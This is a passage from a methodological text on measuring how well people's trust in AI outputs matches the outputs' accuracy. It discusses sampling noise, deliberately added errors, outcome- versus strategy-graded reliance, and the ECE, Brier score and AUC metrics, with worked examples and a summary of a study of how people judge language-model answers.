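Partly correct answers cause a similar problem. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), the AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. The experimenters put its accuracy at 70 per cent, which would be right if a second-best medicine counts as half correct. But when they measured overreliance, they counted following a second-best recommendation as a full error. Participants asked how often "the AI is correct" could rightly answer either 60 or 70 per cent, so they need to know which definition applies.

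### Luck in the draw

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time will average 12 correct outputs per set of 15 randomly drawn cases, but the number will vary from set to set. The standard deviation of its accuracy on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is its long-run accuracy. For 15 cases that is √(0.8 × 0.2/15) = 0.103, or about 10 percentage points. About one set in six will contain ten or fewer correct outputs (67 per cent at most), and another one in six will contain 14 or 15 (at least 93 per cent).

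Suppose a developer truthfully tells participants that a model is 80 per cent accurate and never shows them any outcomes. A participant who gives every output an 80 per cent chance of being correct has made good use of what she knows. But if ten of the 15 outputs in her set are correct, she will seem to overtrust the model by 13 points, and if 14 are correct, she will seem to undertrust it by 13.

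Recruiting more people doesn't solve this if they all see the same 15 cases. A thousand participants would give a very precise estimate of the gap, but the gap would still depend partly on which cases happened to be chosen. Adding cases helps, but slowly. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy, it takes 64 cases to bring the standard deviation of its measured accuracy down to 5 points. Precision and recall are even less stable because they are calculated from fewer cases. If the skin-lesion classifier had found the one melanoma it missed, its accuracy would have risen by 7 points and its recall by 33.

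An easier solution is to draw several sets of problems and assign participants to them at random. For each task, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sampled ten sequences of 30 problems, with AI assistants that were right 71 or 64 per cent of the time. With ten independent sets of that size, the AI's average accuracy across all the sets has a standard deviation of less than 3 percentage points, although the accuracy each participant sees still depends on which problems happen to be in her set.

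The right benchmark depends on the question users are asked. For "How many of these 15 were correct?", it is the model's realised performance on those 15 cases. For "How often is this model right?", it is the model's long-run accuracy, which is best estimated on a large test set of similar cases.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers often choose cases so that participants see enough errors to test whether they notice them. If a model is right 98 per cent of the time, a random set of 20 outputs has a two-in-three chance of containing no errors. For the X-ray study, Baltay and colleagues fixed the number of errors at 15 in 50, reasoning that a nearly perfect model would give students little opportunity to show either over-reliance or appropriate scepticism.

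Adding errors to the test cases makes reasonable people look overtrusting. Suppose a model reads 1,000 handwritten forms, 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and that 90 of the correctly read forms and 60 of the misread ones are smudged. A clerk who has used the model for years has learned that it is right on 60 per cent of smudged forms (90 of 150) and 95 per cent of clean ones (810 of 850). Her trust therefore matches the model's performance on the forms she handles.

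A researcher now tests her on ten correct and ten incorrect outputs, picked at random from each group. About seven of the twenty forms will be smudged and thirteen clean, so her ratings will average (7 × 60 + 13 × 95)/20, or about 83 per cent, but only 50 per cent of the outputs are correct. The researcher would conclude that she overtrusts the model by 33 points, even though only the proportion of errors has changed.

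The study still measures her discrimination correctly, because she gives correct outputs an average of 92 per cent and incorrect ones an average of 74, just as she does at work. A set with extra errors is therefore fine for measuring discrimination, as long as the researcher picks at random within the correct and incorrect groups. To estimate the overall gap, the researcher can weight the two averages by how often correct and incorrect outputs occur at work. The result, 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 74, is about 90 per cent, which matches the model's accuracy there. It would also be fair to tell participants that half of the outputs are wrong, but they would then be judging a situation unlike normal use.

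Weighting can't correct for choosing cases because they are unusually hard. If participants can't tell that the cases are hard, they have no reason to lower their ratings, and the researcher may not know how common such cases are in practice.

The mix of cases affects some benchmarks far more than others. Melanomas made up a fifth of the skin-lesion set. If they made up one lesion in a hundred, and the classifier's error rates on melanomas and on moles stayed the same, its accuracy would be about 83 per cent, but its precision would fall from 50 to about 4 per cent, because nearly all its cancer warnings would be for the many harmless moles.

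The order of the cases can matter too. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* made the AI's first two recommendations correct because early errors can make people distrust a system. It then lowered the AI's accuracy on the later questions to keep the average at 70 per cent. Anyone who judged the AI by its first recommendations would reasonably have expected too much of it.

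### Sound judgments that turn out wrong

Even with a natural set of cases, comparing a rating with one outcome can be unfair. If a user gives a well-supported answer a 95 per cent chance of being correct and it turns out to be wrong, the user hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because one in twenty such answers should be wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates two standards that researchers had been mixing up as "appropriate reliance." Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if people accept the AI's correct recommendations and reject its incorrect ones. Under the strategy-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if people accept a recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and otherwise reject it.

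Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard for two reasons. First, the outcome-graded standard can't be applied until the result is known, and under it a patient who chose the best doctor in the world but was unlucky would have chosen inappropriately. Second, it can lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications have the same details and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who accepted both predictions would be judged right once and wrong once, though she had no way to tell the applications apart.

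Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, apply the same principle to experiments in general. They would judge a person who takes an umbrella by the forecast she saw and what she stood to lose, whether or not it rained. To judge decisions this way, an experimenter has to give participants enough information to work out the best decision. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants that much information in at least one condition.

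Outcome grading is still the norm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three main views of appropriate reliance, all of which score decisions by whether the AI's advice was correct. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) recommends the same approach for lawyers, with one rate for how often they accept correct output and another for how often they catch incorrect output.

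Luck in individual outcomes averages out when researchers calculate the average signed gap between a user's trust and the outcomes, provided that the cases are numerous and the researcher hasn't added errors. If a user rates 100 outputs at 90 per cent and 90 of them are correct, her gap is −10 on each of the 90 correct outputs and +90 on each of the 10 incorrect ones, which averages zero. This is why researchers can measure calibration from outcomes.

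Rating more outputs doesn't improve every statistic. Suppose a model is 80 per cent accurate and nothing distinguishes its good outputs from its bad ones, so a user correctly rates each output at 80 per cent. Her absolute gap is 20 points on four outputs in five and 80 points on the fifth, which averages 32 points however many outputs she rates. Her over-reliance rate doesn't improve either. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time on her own, her best policy is to follow the model every time, which means accepting all of its errors.

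Outcome grading can even make under-reliance look like over-reliance. Suppose this model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases, and another user accepts 17 of its 20 errors and rejects 8 of its 80 correct answers. Over-reliance seems to be her main problem because it accounts for 17 of her 25 mistakes. But she would have made only 20 mistakes by following every recommendation.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed this contradiction in published experiments. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the probability for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff. A probability above the ideal is over-reliance and one below it is under-reliance. They separately measure how much payoff people lose by following the AI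 in the wrong cases, which is a failure of discrimination. They judge a person's policy over the whole set of cases, so a single unlucky outcome can't make the policy inappropriate.

### What participants could have known

Fok and Weld suggest several kinds of evidence that the expectation in the strategy-graded standard could rest on, including the AI's past performance, the features of the case, the recommendation itself and any explanation. A photographer, for example, may trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. Someone who knows that a model rarely gives false alarms can accept its positive results and check only the negative ones.

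For ratings, the fair benchmark depends on what the participants had in front of them:

- If they know only the model's accuracy and can't judge the outputs themselves, compare their ratings with that figure.
- If they see a calibrated confidence score for each output, compare each rating with the score.
- If they learn the correct answer after each case, compare later ratings with an estimate that combines what they knew at the start with the outcomes so far.
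- If they can check the outputs, as an accountant can check a sum, compare each rating with whether the output was correct.

In the experiment reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, only the researchers knew the true diagnoses. Participants had to judge the predictions from the image, the scores and the highlighted areas. Ratings that don't match the accuracy of the predictions in their set may therefore be what Schlicker and colleagues call justified but inaccurate. Comparing ratings with realised accuracy is still worthwhile, because a designer needs to know whether users misjudge how accurate the model is.

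Showing outcomes lets participants adjust, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people learn very little from a single trial, so experiments that depend on feedback need many trials.

Some decisions have no right answer that a researcher can check. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes a hiker who asks an AI tool which way to go at a fork in the trail. It correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and injures her head. A researcher could measure her trust in the tool's claims about distance, because distance is easy to check, but nobody can check which path would have been best for her overall. The paper also warns that an AI system may change what a user wants, which would change the standard for judging its advice.

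Company strategy poses a similar problem because results may take years. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the meantime. This is sensible for managers, but it replaces a record of performance with another judgment, and researchers who do the same should say so.

### Testing whether performance causes trust

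Users' trust ratings can closely match even a fair benchmark by luck, as when a visitor trusts an online shop because of its polished design and the shop happens to be trustworthy. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to tell the difference:

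1. Measure users' trust.
2. Change the model's real quality, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted.

Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants worked with classifiers at three levels of accuracy, the best at 0.97 and the worst at 0.03. The experimenters measured trust by how far people moved towards the classifier's answers and away from the truth. No classifier earned more trust than one at a higher accuracy level. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) describes an image-detection system whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same during use. The experimenters detected no significant effect of these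 changes on trust, but people who had to correct the system's output trusted it less, regardless of how its accuracy changed.

A failed test can mean that users ignored the change or that they couldn't see it. If users can't see outcomes or check the outputs, a drop in accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent gives them no reason to change their ratings. Researchers should change the evidence on screen along with the model, while keeping the design and wording the same. They can also run the test in reverse by improving the interface without changing the model, in which case any rise in trust would be unwarranted.

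Users' trust can change too much as well as too little when accuracy changes. If accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, users' estimates of it should rise by 20 points. A rise of 5 points shows some warranted trust but poor resolution, and a rise of 40 points is too large. Even a rise of exactly 20 points can leave every estimate 15 points too low, as with Ben and his transcription programs. A study can detect all these errors by reporting both the size of the change in estimates and the gap between estimated and actual accuracy at each level.

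### The view from vehicle research

Some researchers doubt that calibration should be calculated. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue that we learn more about how, why and when people use automation by assessing the balance between trust and a vehicle's capabilities than by measuring it objectively. They write that trust can be well calibrated "regardless of automation performance", and give the example of a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because she expects the car to hand over control. Their example of poor calibration is a person who distrusts an automated car that drives safely and obeys the law.

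Both examples depend on performance data. Two drivers might each get ready just before all nine of the car's requests to take over, but one gets ready ten times in total and the other fifty times. An observer who watched only those nine moments would call both well calibrated, even though the second driver expects five times as many requests as the first. To tell them apart, the observer has to count both the requests and the times each driver got ready without one. In the other example, we can say the person is wrong to distrust the car only because we know it drives safely.

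Walker and colleagues are right that one overall figure can mislead. They argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the distinct situations they have faced, not the kilometres they have driven, since someone who has driven thousands of kilometres on a motorway may never have seen how the car handles roadworks. This is a reason to calculate the gap between trust and performance separately for each kind of situation. Interviews and observation can help researchers decide which situations to separate and explain why a gap exists, but measuring its size and direction requires comparing trust with performance.

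## Computing calibration from ratings and outcomes

For each output i, the researcher records the participant's rating pᵢ, which is the probability she gave that the output was correct, and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was not. Several formulas turn these numbers into a measure of calibration, and they can rank the same participants in opposite orders.

Two hypothetical users rate the outputs of a model that is right on 7 of 10 cases. User A rates every output 0.7. User B rates the seven correct outputs 0.9 and the three wrong ones 0.5.

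| Measure | User A | User B | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

User A does better on the signed gap and ECE, and user B on the Brier score and AUC.

### Signed and absolute gaps

The signed gap is the average rating minus the share of outputs that were correct:

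G = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

User A's average rating is 0.7, the same as the model's accuracy, so her gap is 0. User B's average rating is (7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5)/10 = 0.78, so she overtrusts the model by 0.08.

The absolute gap, |G|, is G without its sign. Researchers should drop the sign only after averaging over the outputs. If they average |pᵢ − yᵢ| instead, user A scores 0.42, because she is off by 0.3 on seven outputs and by 0.7 on three. If she had rated every output 1, her score would have been 0.30, which is lower, and so better, even though she would have been certain about a model that is wrong three times in ten.

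### Expected calibration error

User B's small overall gap conceals two larger ones. She rates the correct outputs 0.1 too low and the wrong ones 0.5 too high. ECE picks this up by sorting the outputs into groups with similar ratings, called bins, and comparing the average rating with the accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, p̄_b is their average rating and ȳ_b is the share that were correct. For user B, this gives 0.7 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.3 × |0.5 − 0| = 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. User A has only one bin, where the average rating and accuracy are both 0.7, so her ECE is 0.

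ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the two are equal when confidence is too high in every bin or too low in every bin. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 0.617, but its success rate was only 0.103, a gap of 0.514. The ECE was 0.513, the same apart from rounding, so the model must have been overconfident at practically every level of stated confidence.

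The result also depends on where the bins begin and end. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own answers, uses ten bins of equal width and warns that results are sensitive to this choice. Suppose a user rates five outputs 0.78, of which three are correct, and five outputs 0.82, all of which are correct. With ten bins, the boundary at 0.8 separates the two groups. In each group, the rating differs from the accuracy by 0.18, so the ECE is 0.18. With four bins of equal width, all ten outputs fall between 0.75 and 1, where the average rating and the accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0. Researchers should therefore fix the bins before they see the data and report how the result changes with a different number of bins.

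### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between rating and outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

User A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and user B scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.082. Lower is better, so user B wins easily. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed why such a result can occur by splitting the score into three parts:

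BS = Σ_k (n_k/n)(p_k − ȳ_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The sums run over the different ratings p_k that a person used, ȳ_k is the accuracy of the outputs rated p_k, and ȳ is the overall accuracy.

| Part | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (Murphy called it reliability) | 0 | 0.082 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score (calibration error − resolution + uncertainty) | 0.21 | 0.082 |

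Calibration error is computed like ECE, but with squared differences. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between outputs with different ratings, and it lowers the score. User B's ratings split the outputs into a group that is always right and a group that is always wrong, which gives the highest resolution possible for these ten outputs. Her resolution lowers her score by more than her calibration error raises it. The equation is exact only if all the outputs in a group have the same rating, so it holds approximately for ratings sorted into bins.

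Uncertainty depends on the cases, not the user. It is 0.25 for a model with 50 per cent accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90 per cent, so raw Brier scores from sets with different accuracies are not comparable. It is more useful to compare each score with the one a person would get by giving every output a rating equal to the set's accuracy. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model's Brier score was 0.351, while a constant rating of 0.103 would have scored 0.093.

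### Area under the curve

AUC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a correct output, picked at random, has a higher rating than a wrong output picked at random, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (1/(n₁n₀)) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(pᵢ > pⱼ) + ½ · 1(pᵢ = pⱼ)]

The index i runs over the n₁ correct outputs and j over the n₀ wrong ones, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With seven correct outputs and three wrong ones, there are 21 pairs. User B rates the correct output higher in all of them, so her AUC is 1. User A rates both outputs the same in every pair, which gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

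AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. If user B halved her ratings, to 0.45 and 0.25, her AUC would still be 1, but she would undertrust the model by 0.31. A study that reports only AUC therefore can't show whether people trust a model too much.

A low AUC isn't always the user's fault either, since nobody can separate good outputs from bad ones that look the same. It helps to know what an ideal user could achieve with the same evidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) generated the AI's confidence scores for its experiment, so it could calculate that an ideal observer would judge 97 per cent of the AI's answers correctly.

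### Which user is better off

User A is better calibrated, but user B's ratings save more time. Assume that their ratings and the outcomes follow the same pattern over many more cases, that checking an output takes 5 minutes, and that an uncaught error wastes 20 minutes. User A expects to lose 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes whenever she accepts an output unchecked, so she checks all ten, which takes 50 minutes. User B expects to lose 2 minutes by accepting an output she rates 0.9 and 10 minutes by accepting one she rates 0.5. She therefore checks only the outputs she rates 0.5 and catches every error in 15 minutes.

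Calibration still matters to user B. If an uncaught error wastes only 8 minutes, she expects to lose 4 minutes by accepting an output she rates 0.5. Checking it takes 5 minutes, so she accepts all three outputs with that rating. All three are wrong, and she loses 24 minutes when checking them would have taken 15.

Her problem is easier to fix than user A's, though. If she learns that outputs she rates 0.5 are nearly always wrong, she can lower those ratings. Similar advice wouldn't help user A, whose ratings contain no information about which outputs to check. A study should therefore always report a measure of discrimination as well as calibration.

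### Too few ratings per person

A typical participant rates 15 to 40 outputs, which is too few for a meaningful ECE. Imagine a perfectly calibrated user who rates three outputs 0.7, each of which really has a 0.7 chance of being correct. The accuracy in that bin can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so it can never match her rating:

| Correct outputs | Probability | Accuracy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
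| 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 1 | 0.30 |

Multiplying each error by its probability and adding the results gives an expected error of about 0.21, all of it due to chance. With 30 outputs in the bin it would be about 0.07, and with 300 about 0.02. Errors in different bins can't cancel because ECE takes the absolute value of each. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration error, likewise points out that the usual estimate for a model is positive even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

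This inflation is larger for users who make finer distinctions. Take two perfectly calibrated users who each rate 40 outputs. One rates every output 0.7 and has an expected ECE of about 0.06. The other uses the whole scale, with four outputs in each of ten bins, and has an expected ECE of about 0.16. A researcher comparing their scores would wrongly conclude that the second user was much worse calibrated. For the same reason, an intervention that taught users to use more of the scale could seem to harm their calibration.

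The absolute gap is also inflated, but less. A perfectly calibrated user who rates ten outputs at 0.7 has an expected absolute gap of 0.11. The signed gap isn't inflated, because good and bad luck cancel out over many participants who see different cases.

Using fewer bins reduces the inflation but allows more errors to cancel within a bin, as with the ratings of 0.78 and 0.82. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) cites a result that binning understates the true error with unlimited data. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive limits on the bias and find the number of bins that makes those limits tightest. Their tests used deep-learning models, which can rate thousands of cases, but no choice of bins solves the problem with 20 ratings from one person.

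A simulation shows how much of an ECE is due to chance. The researcher keeps the participant's ratings and simulates the outcomes, so that an output she rated 0.7 is correct with probability 0.7. Repeating this a thousand times and averaging the results gives the ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated person with those ratings. If that average is 0.16 and the participant's actual ECE is 0.18, there is little evidence that she is miscalibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* uses similar simulations, in which the researchers choose the true relation between confidence and accuracy, to measure how far the estimate is off.

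*V-ECE* offers another solution. The researcher uses part of the data to learn a correction for the ratings, then estimates miscalibration by how much the correction improves the ratings in the rest. A bad correction can only lower this estimate, so noise is no longer mistaken for miscalibration. But this method also needs more ratings than most participants give.

### Averages that hide opposite errors

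Pooling everyone's ratings before computing ECE puts more ratings in each bin, but one person's overtrust can then cancel another's undertrust. Suppose two participants each rate 20 outputs at 0.8. The first saw 12 correct outputs and the second saw 20, so the first overtrusts the model by 0.2 and the second undertrusts it by 0.2. Together they rated 40 outputs at 0.8, of which 32 were correct, so the pooled ECE and the average of their signed gaps are both 0.

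Opposite errors on different outputs cancel in the same way. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, of which 296 were correct. After the researchers rescaled the model's confidence scores, the average score was 0.531, almost equal to the model's accuracy. The signed gap was −0.003, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to +0.04. But the ECE was 0.157 and the AUC only 0.62. The Brier score was 0.271, slightly worse than the 0.249 that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy would have given.

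Before rescaling, the average score was 0.973, the gap was +0.438, and the AUC was 0.64. Rescaling removed nearly all of the overconfidence but barely changed discrimination. Similarly, warning users that a model makes many mistakes may bring their average rating down to the right level without helping them find the mistakes.

A study should therefore show how the gaps vary between people and between outputs. A histogram of the participants' signed gaps is a good start, but some of its spread will be due to chance in which cases were drawn.

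### The subtraction artefact

Many studies compute a gap for each participant and then test what explains the differences between the gaps. This can produce a large effect from ratings that never changed. Imagine that participants see one of three sets of 15 cases and that everyone, whatever the set, answers 0.70:

| Correct outputs in the set | Accuracy | Average rating | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
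| 8 of 15 | 0.53 | 0.70 | +0.17 |
| 10 of 15 | 0.67 | 0.70 | +0.03 |
| 12 of 15 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The gaps differ by up to 27 points even though the judgments did not differ. In a statistical test, the set of cases would have a large effect on "calibration", but that effect would come entirely from differences in accuracy, because the researcher subtracted each accuracy from the same constant.

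The artefact remains when ratings vary, as real ones do. Suppose the ratings scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.13, again regardless of the set, and equal numbers of people see each set. The variance of the ratings is 0.13² = 0.0169, and the variance of the three accuracies is about 0.0119. The set then explains none of the variance in the ratings, but 0.0119/(0.0169 + 0.0119), or 41 per cent, of the variance in the gaps. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* similarly reports that the set of skin lesions explained far more of the variance in gaps than in ratings.

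When the gap between ratings and accuracy differs greatly between sets of cases, this suggests that participants did not adjust enough to how good the model was on their set. If they had noticed and adjusted fully, their ratings would have risen with accuracy and the gaps would have been equal.

Absolute gaps can also make people seem well calibrated by coincidence. In the table, the gaps are 0.17, 0.03 and 0.10. The people who saw the middle set have the smallest gap because the answer everyone gave happened to be close to that set's accuracy.

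Psychologists have had a similar argument about the hard–easy effect, the finding that people are most overconfident on hard questions and may be underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest explanation, that confidence is only loosely related to accuracy and difficulty affects accuracy more directly. Harder questions lower accuracy a lot and confidence a little, so the difference between them grows even if people have no special bias about hard questions.

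The gap is still accurate as a description. Participants who saw the set with 53 per cent accuracy did overtrust the model on those cases by 17 points. But gaps can differ between participants who judge the model the same way, because the sets they saw differ in accuracy. Comparisons between experimental conditions are safer if the researcher gives every condition the same mix of sets. Average accuracy is then the same in every condition, so any difference in average gaps is a difference in average ratings.

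### Modelling the ratings

The remedy is to analyse the ratings themselves and to put performance on the other side of the equation, as something that may or may not explain them. For participant i and output j in a set with accuracy a, a suitable model is:

ratingᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁(cⱼ − a) + β₂(a − ā) + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and ā is the average accuracy across the sets. Each coefficient has a plain meaning:

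- β₀ is the average rating at average accuracy, so β₀ − ā is the overall signed gap.
- β₁ is how much higher people rate correct outputs than wrong ones in the same set. It is 0 for user A and 0.4 for user B.
- β₂ is how much the average rating rises when the accuracy of the set rises. It is 1 if ratings follow accuracy point for point and 0 if everyone answers 0.70.

The coefficient β₂ can be above 0 even if nobody forms an impression of the set as a whole. If people rate correct outputs 0.2 higher than wrong ones in every set, a set with more correct outputs gets a higher average rating, and both β₁ and β₂ are 0.2. β₂ must be larger than β₁ to suggest that people also judged the set. They can do that only if the screen shows information about the set, such as the outcomes of earlier cases.

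The terms uᵢ and vⱼ are random effects, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining error. The term uᵢ allows for people who give high ratings to everything, and vⱼ allows for outputs that look convincing to everyone. Without uᵢ, the analysis treats 40 ratings from one person like ratings from 40 people. Without vⱼ, it treats a result about a handful of outputs as if it held for all similar outputs. The researcher should also let β₁ vary between participants if there are enough data, because some people discriminate better than others.

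*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recent workshop paper, shows how much these choices matter. The researchers had 24 people judge 15 answers by GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. Their statistical model had a random effect for the question but none for the participant. A bigger problem is that only seven of the answers were wrong. The researchers divided the answers into short, medium and long ones, so each length had two or three wrong answers on average. If one of them contained an obvious mistake, its length would seem to help people spot errors.

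To test an intervention, the researcher adds the experimental condition and its interaction with correctness to the regression. An explanation that raises all ratings by 0.1 changes the average but not β₁, whereas one that helps people find mistakes increases β₁. The researcher could not distinguish these effects by analyzing absolute gaps, because both might bring the average rating closer to the AI model's accuracy.

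Another approach reverses the regression, predicting outcomes from ratings. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) does this for people's confidence in their own decisions, with a separate intercept for each participant, and treats a steeper slope as better calibration. But a steep slope shows only that accuracy rises with confidence. The ratings could still all be too low, as Ben's estimates for the three transcription programs were.

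Ratings can't go below 0 or above 1, and many people use the ends of the scale, so researchers should check the straight-line model's result with a model designed for bounded data. Three sets give only three values of accuracy from which to estimate β₂, so a study of whether people respond to accuracy needs many sets, even if that leaves fewer people for each.

### Showing that ratings match a benchmark

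Researchers sometimes test whether the average rating differs from a benchmark and, if the difference is not statistically significant, conclude that trust matches performance. This conclusion can be wrong, because a small study can miss a large difference. Suppose 16 participants rate a model's outputs 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between participants, and the model's accuracy on their cases is 0.76. The gap is −0.06 and its standard error is 0.16/√16 = 0.04, so the difference isn't significant (p ≈ 0.15). But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.145 to +0.025, so the data are compatible with undertrust of 14 percentage points.

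An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher first decides how large a gap would be too small to matter, for example 0.05 in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests:

1. Is the gap significantly above −0.05?
2. Is the gap significantly below +0.05?

The researcher can conclude that the gap is too small to matter if one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level show both that it is above −0.05 and that it is below +0.05. This is equivalent to the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lying between those limits. In the small study, the interval runs from about −0.13 to +0.01, so the study has shown neither a difference nor a match.

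A study with 400 participants, the same spread and an average rating of 0.74 would have a gap of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.008. The p-value is about 0.01, so the ratings differ significantly from the benchmark, but the 90 per cent interval, from −0.033 to −0.007, lies well inside the margin. The usual test therefore finds a mismatch in this study and not in the small one, even though only this study provides good evidence that trust and performance are close.

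The acceptable margin of error should come from the decisions people make with the model, not from the data. Suppose users should check any output with less than a 75 per cent chance of being correct. An error of 5 points will seldom change what they do if most outputs are far from that threshold, but the margin has to be narrower if many are close to it.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* compared trust with six benchmarks and counted a non-significant difference as an overlap. It also adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, which guards against false claims of a difference by making differences harder to establish. This is the wrong direction for a claim that trust matches a benchmark, because it makes the claim easier to support.

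### What people think language models know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) is the best-known application of ECE and AUC to users of language models. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers gave 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation for every question, and asked them to state the probability that the answer was correct. Participants never saw the model's own confidence score.

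GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

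In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models produced by default:

| Model | ECE, model's confidence | ECE, people's ratings | AUC, model's confidence | AUC, people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

An AUC of 0.59 means that people would rate a correct answer higher than a wrong one about 59 per cent of the time. The models' own scores were higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. So the scores contained information about which answers were doubtful that the models' explanations didn't convey.

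On the trivia questions, people's ECE was almost as low as the model's, but their AUC was no better than on the academic questions. Users of the third model were in much the same position as user A, with more left to learn than their ECE alone would suggest.

ECE doesn't show whether ratings are too high or too low, so Steyvers and colleagues also report an overconfidence error, which includes only the bins where the average rating is above the accuracy and gives more weight to high ratings. This error was 0.220 for users who read GPT-3.5's explanations and 0.064 for the model's own confidence, so most of the users' miscalibration was overtrust.

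They computed AUC separately for each participant and averaged the results. This is sound because one person's AUC is noisy but unbiased. With about 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, its standard error is roughly 0.09, so the average over 40 people is quite precise. They pooled the ratings to compute ECE because no single person had given enough of them. Pooling avoids most of the upward bias that ECE has in small samples, but opposite errors by different people may cancel. The 41 people who judged GPT-3.5 gave 1,640 ratings, but these covered at most 350 questions, and all ratings of the same question share one outcome, so pooling adds less information than the number of ratings suggests.

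The paper's printed formula for AUC gives no credit for ties, so anyone who copies it would get an AUC of 0 for user A instead of 0.5. The actual calculation probably counted ties as half, because the paper also says that 0.5 means chance performance, which is true only if ties count that way. Ties are likely because people tend to choose round numbers. If a tenth of the pairs are ties, giving them no credit lowers AUC by 0.05, which is half of these participants' advantage over guessing.

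#### The effect of longer explanations

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", without reasons. People gave the highest ratings to answers with long explanations and the lowest to answers without reasons.

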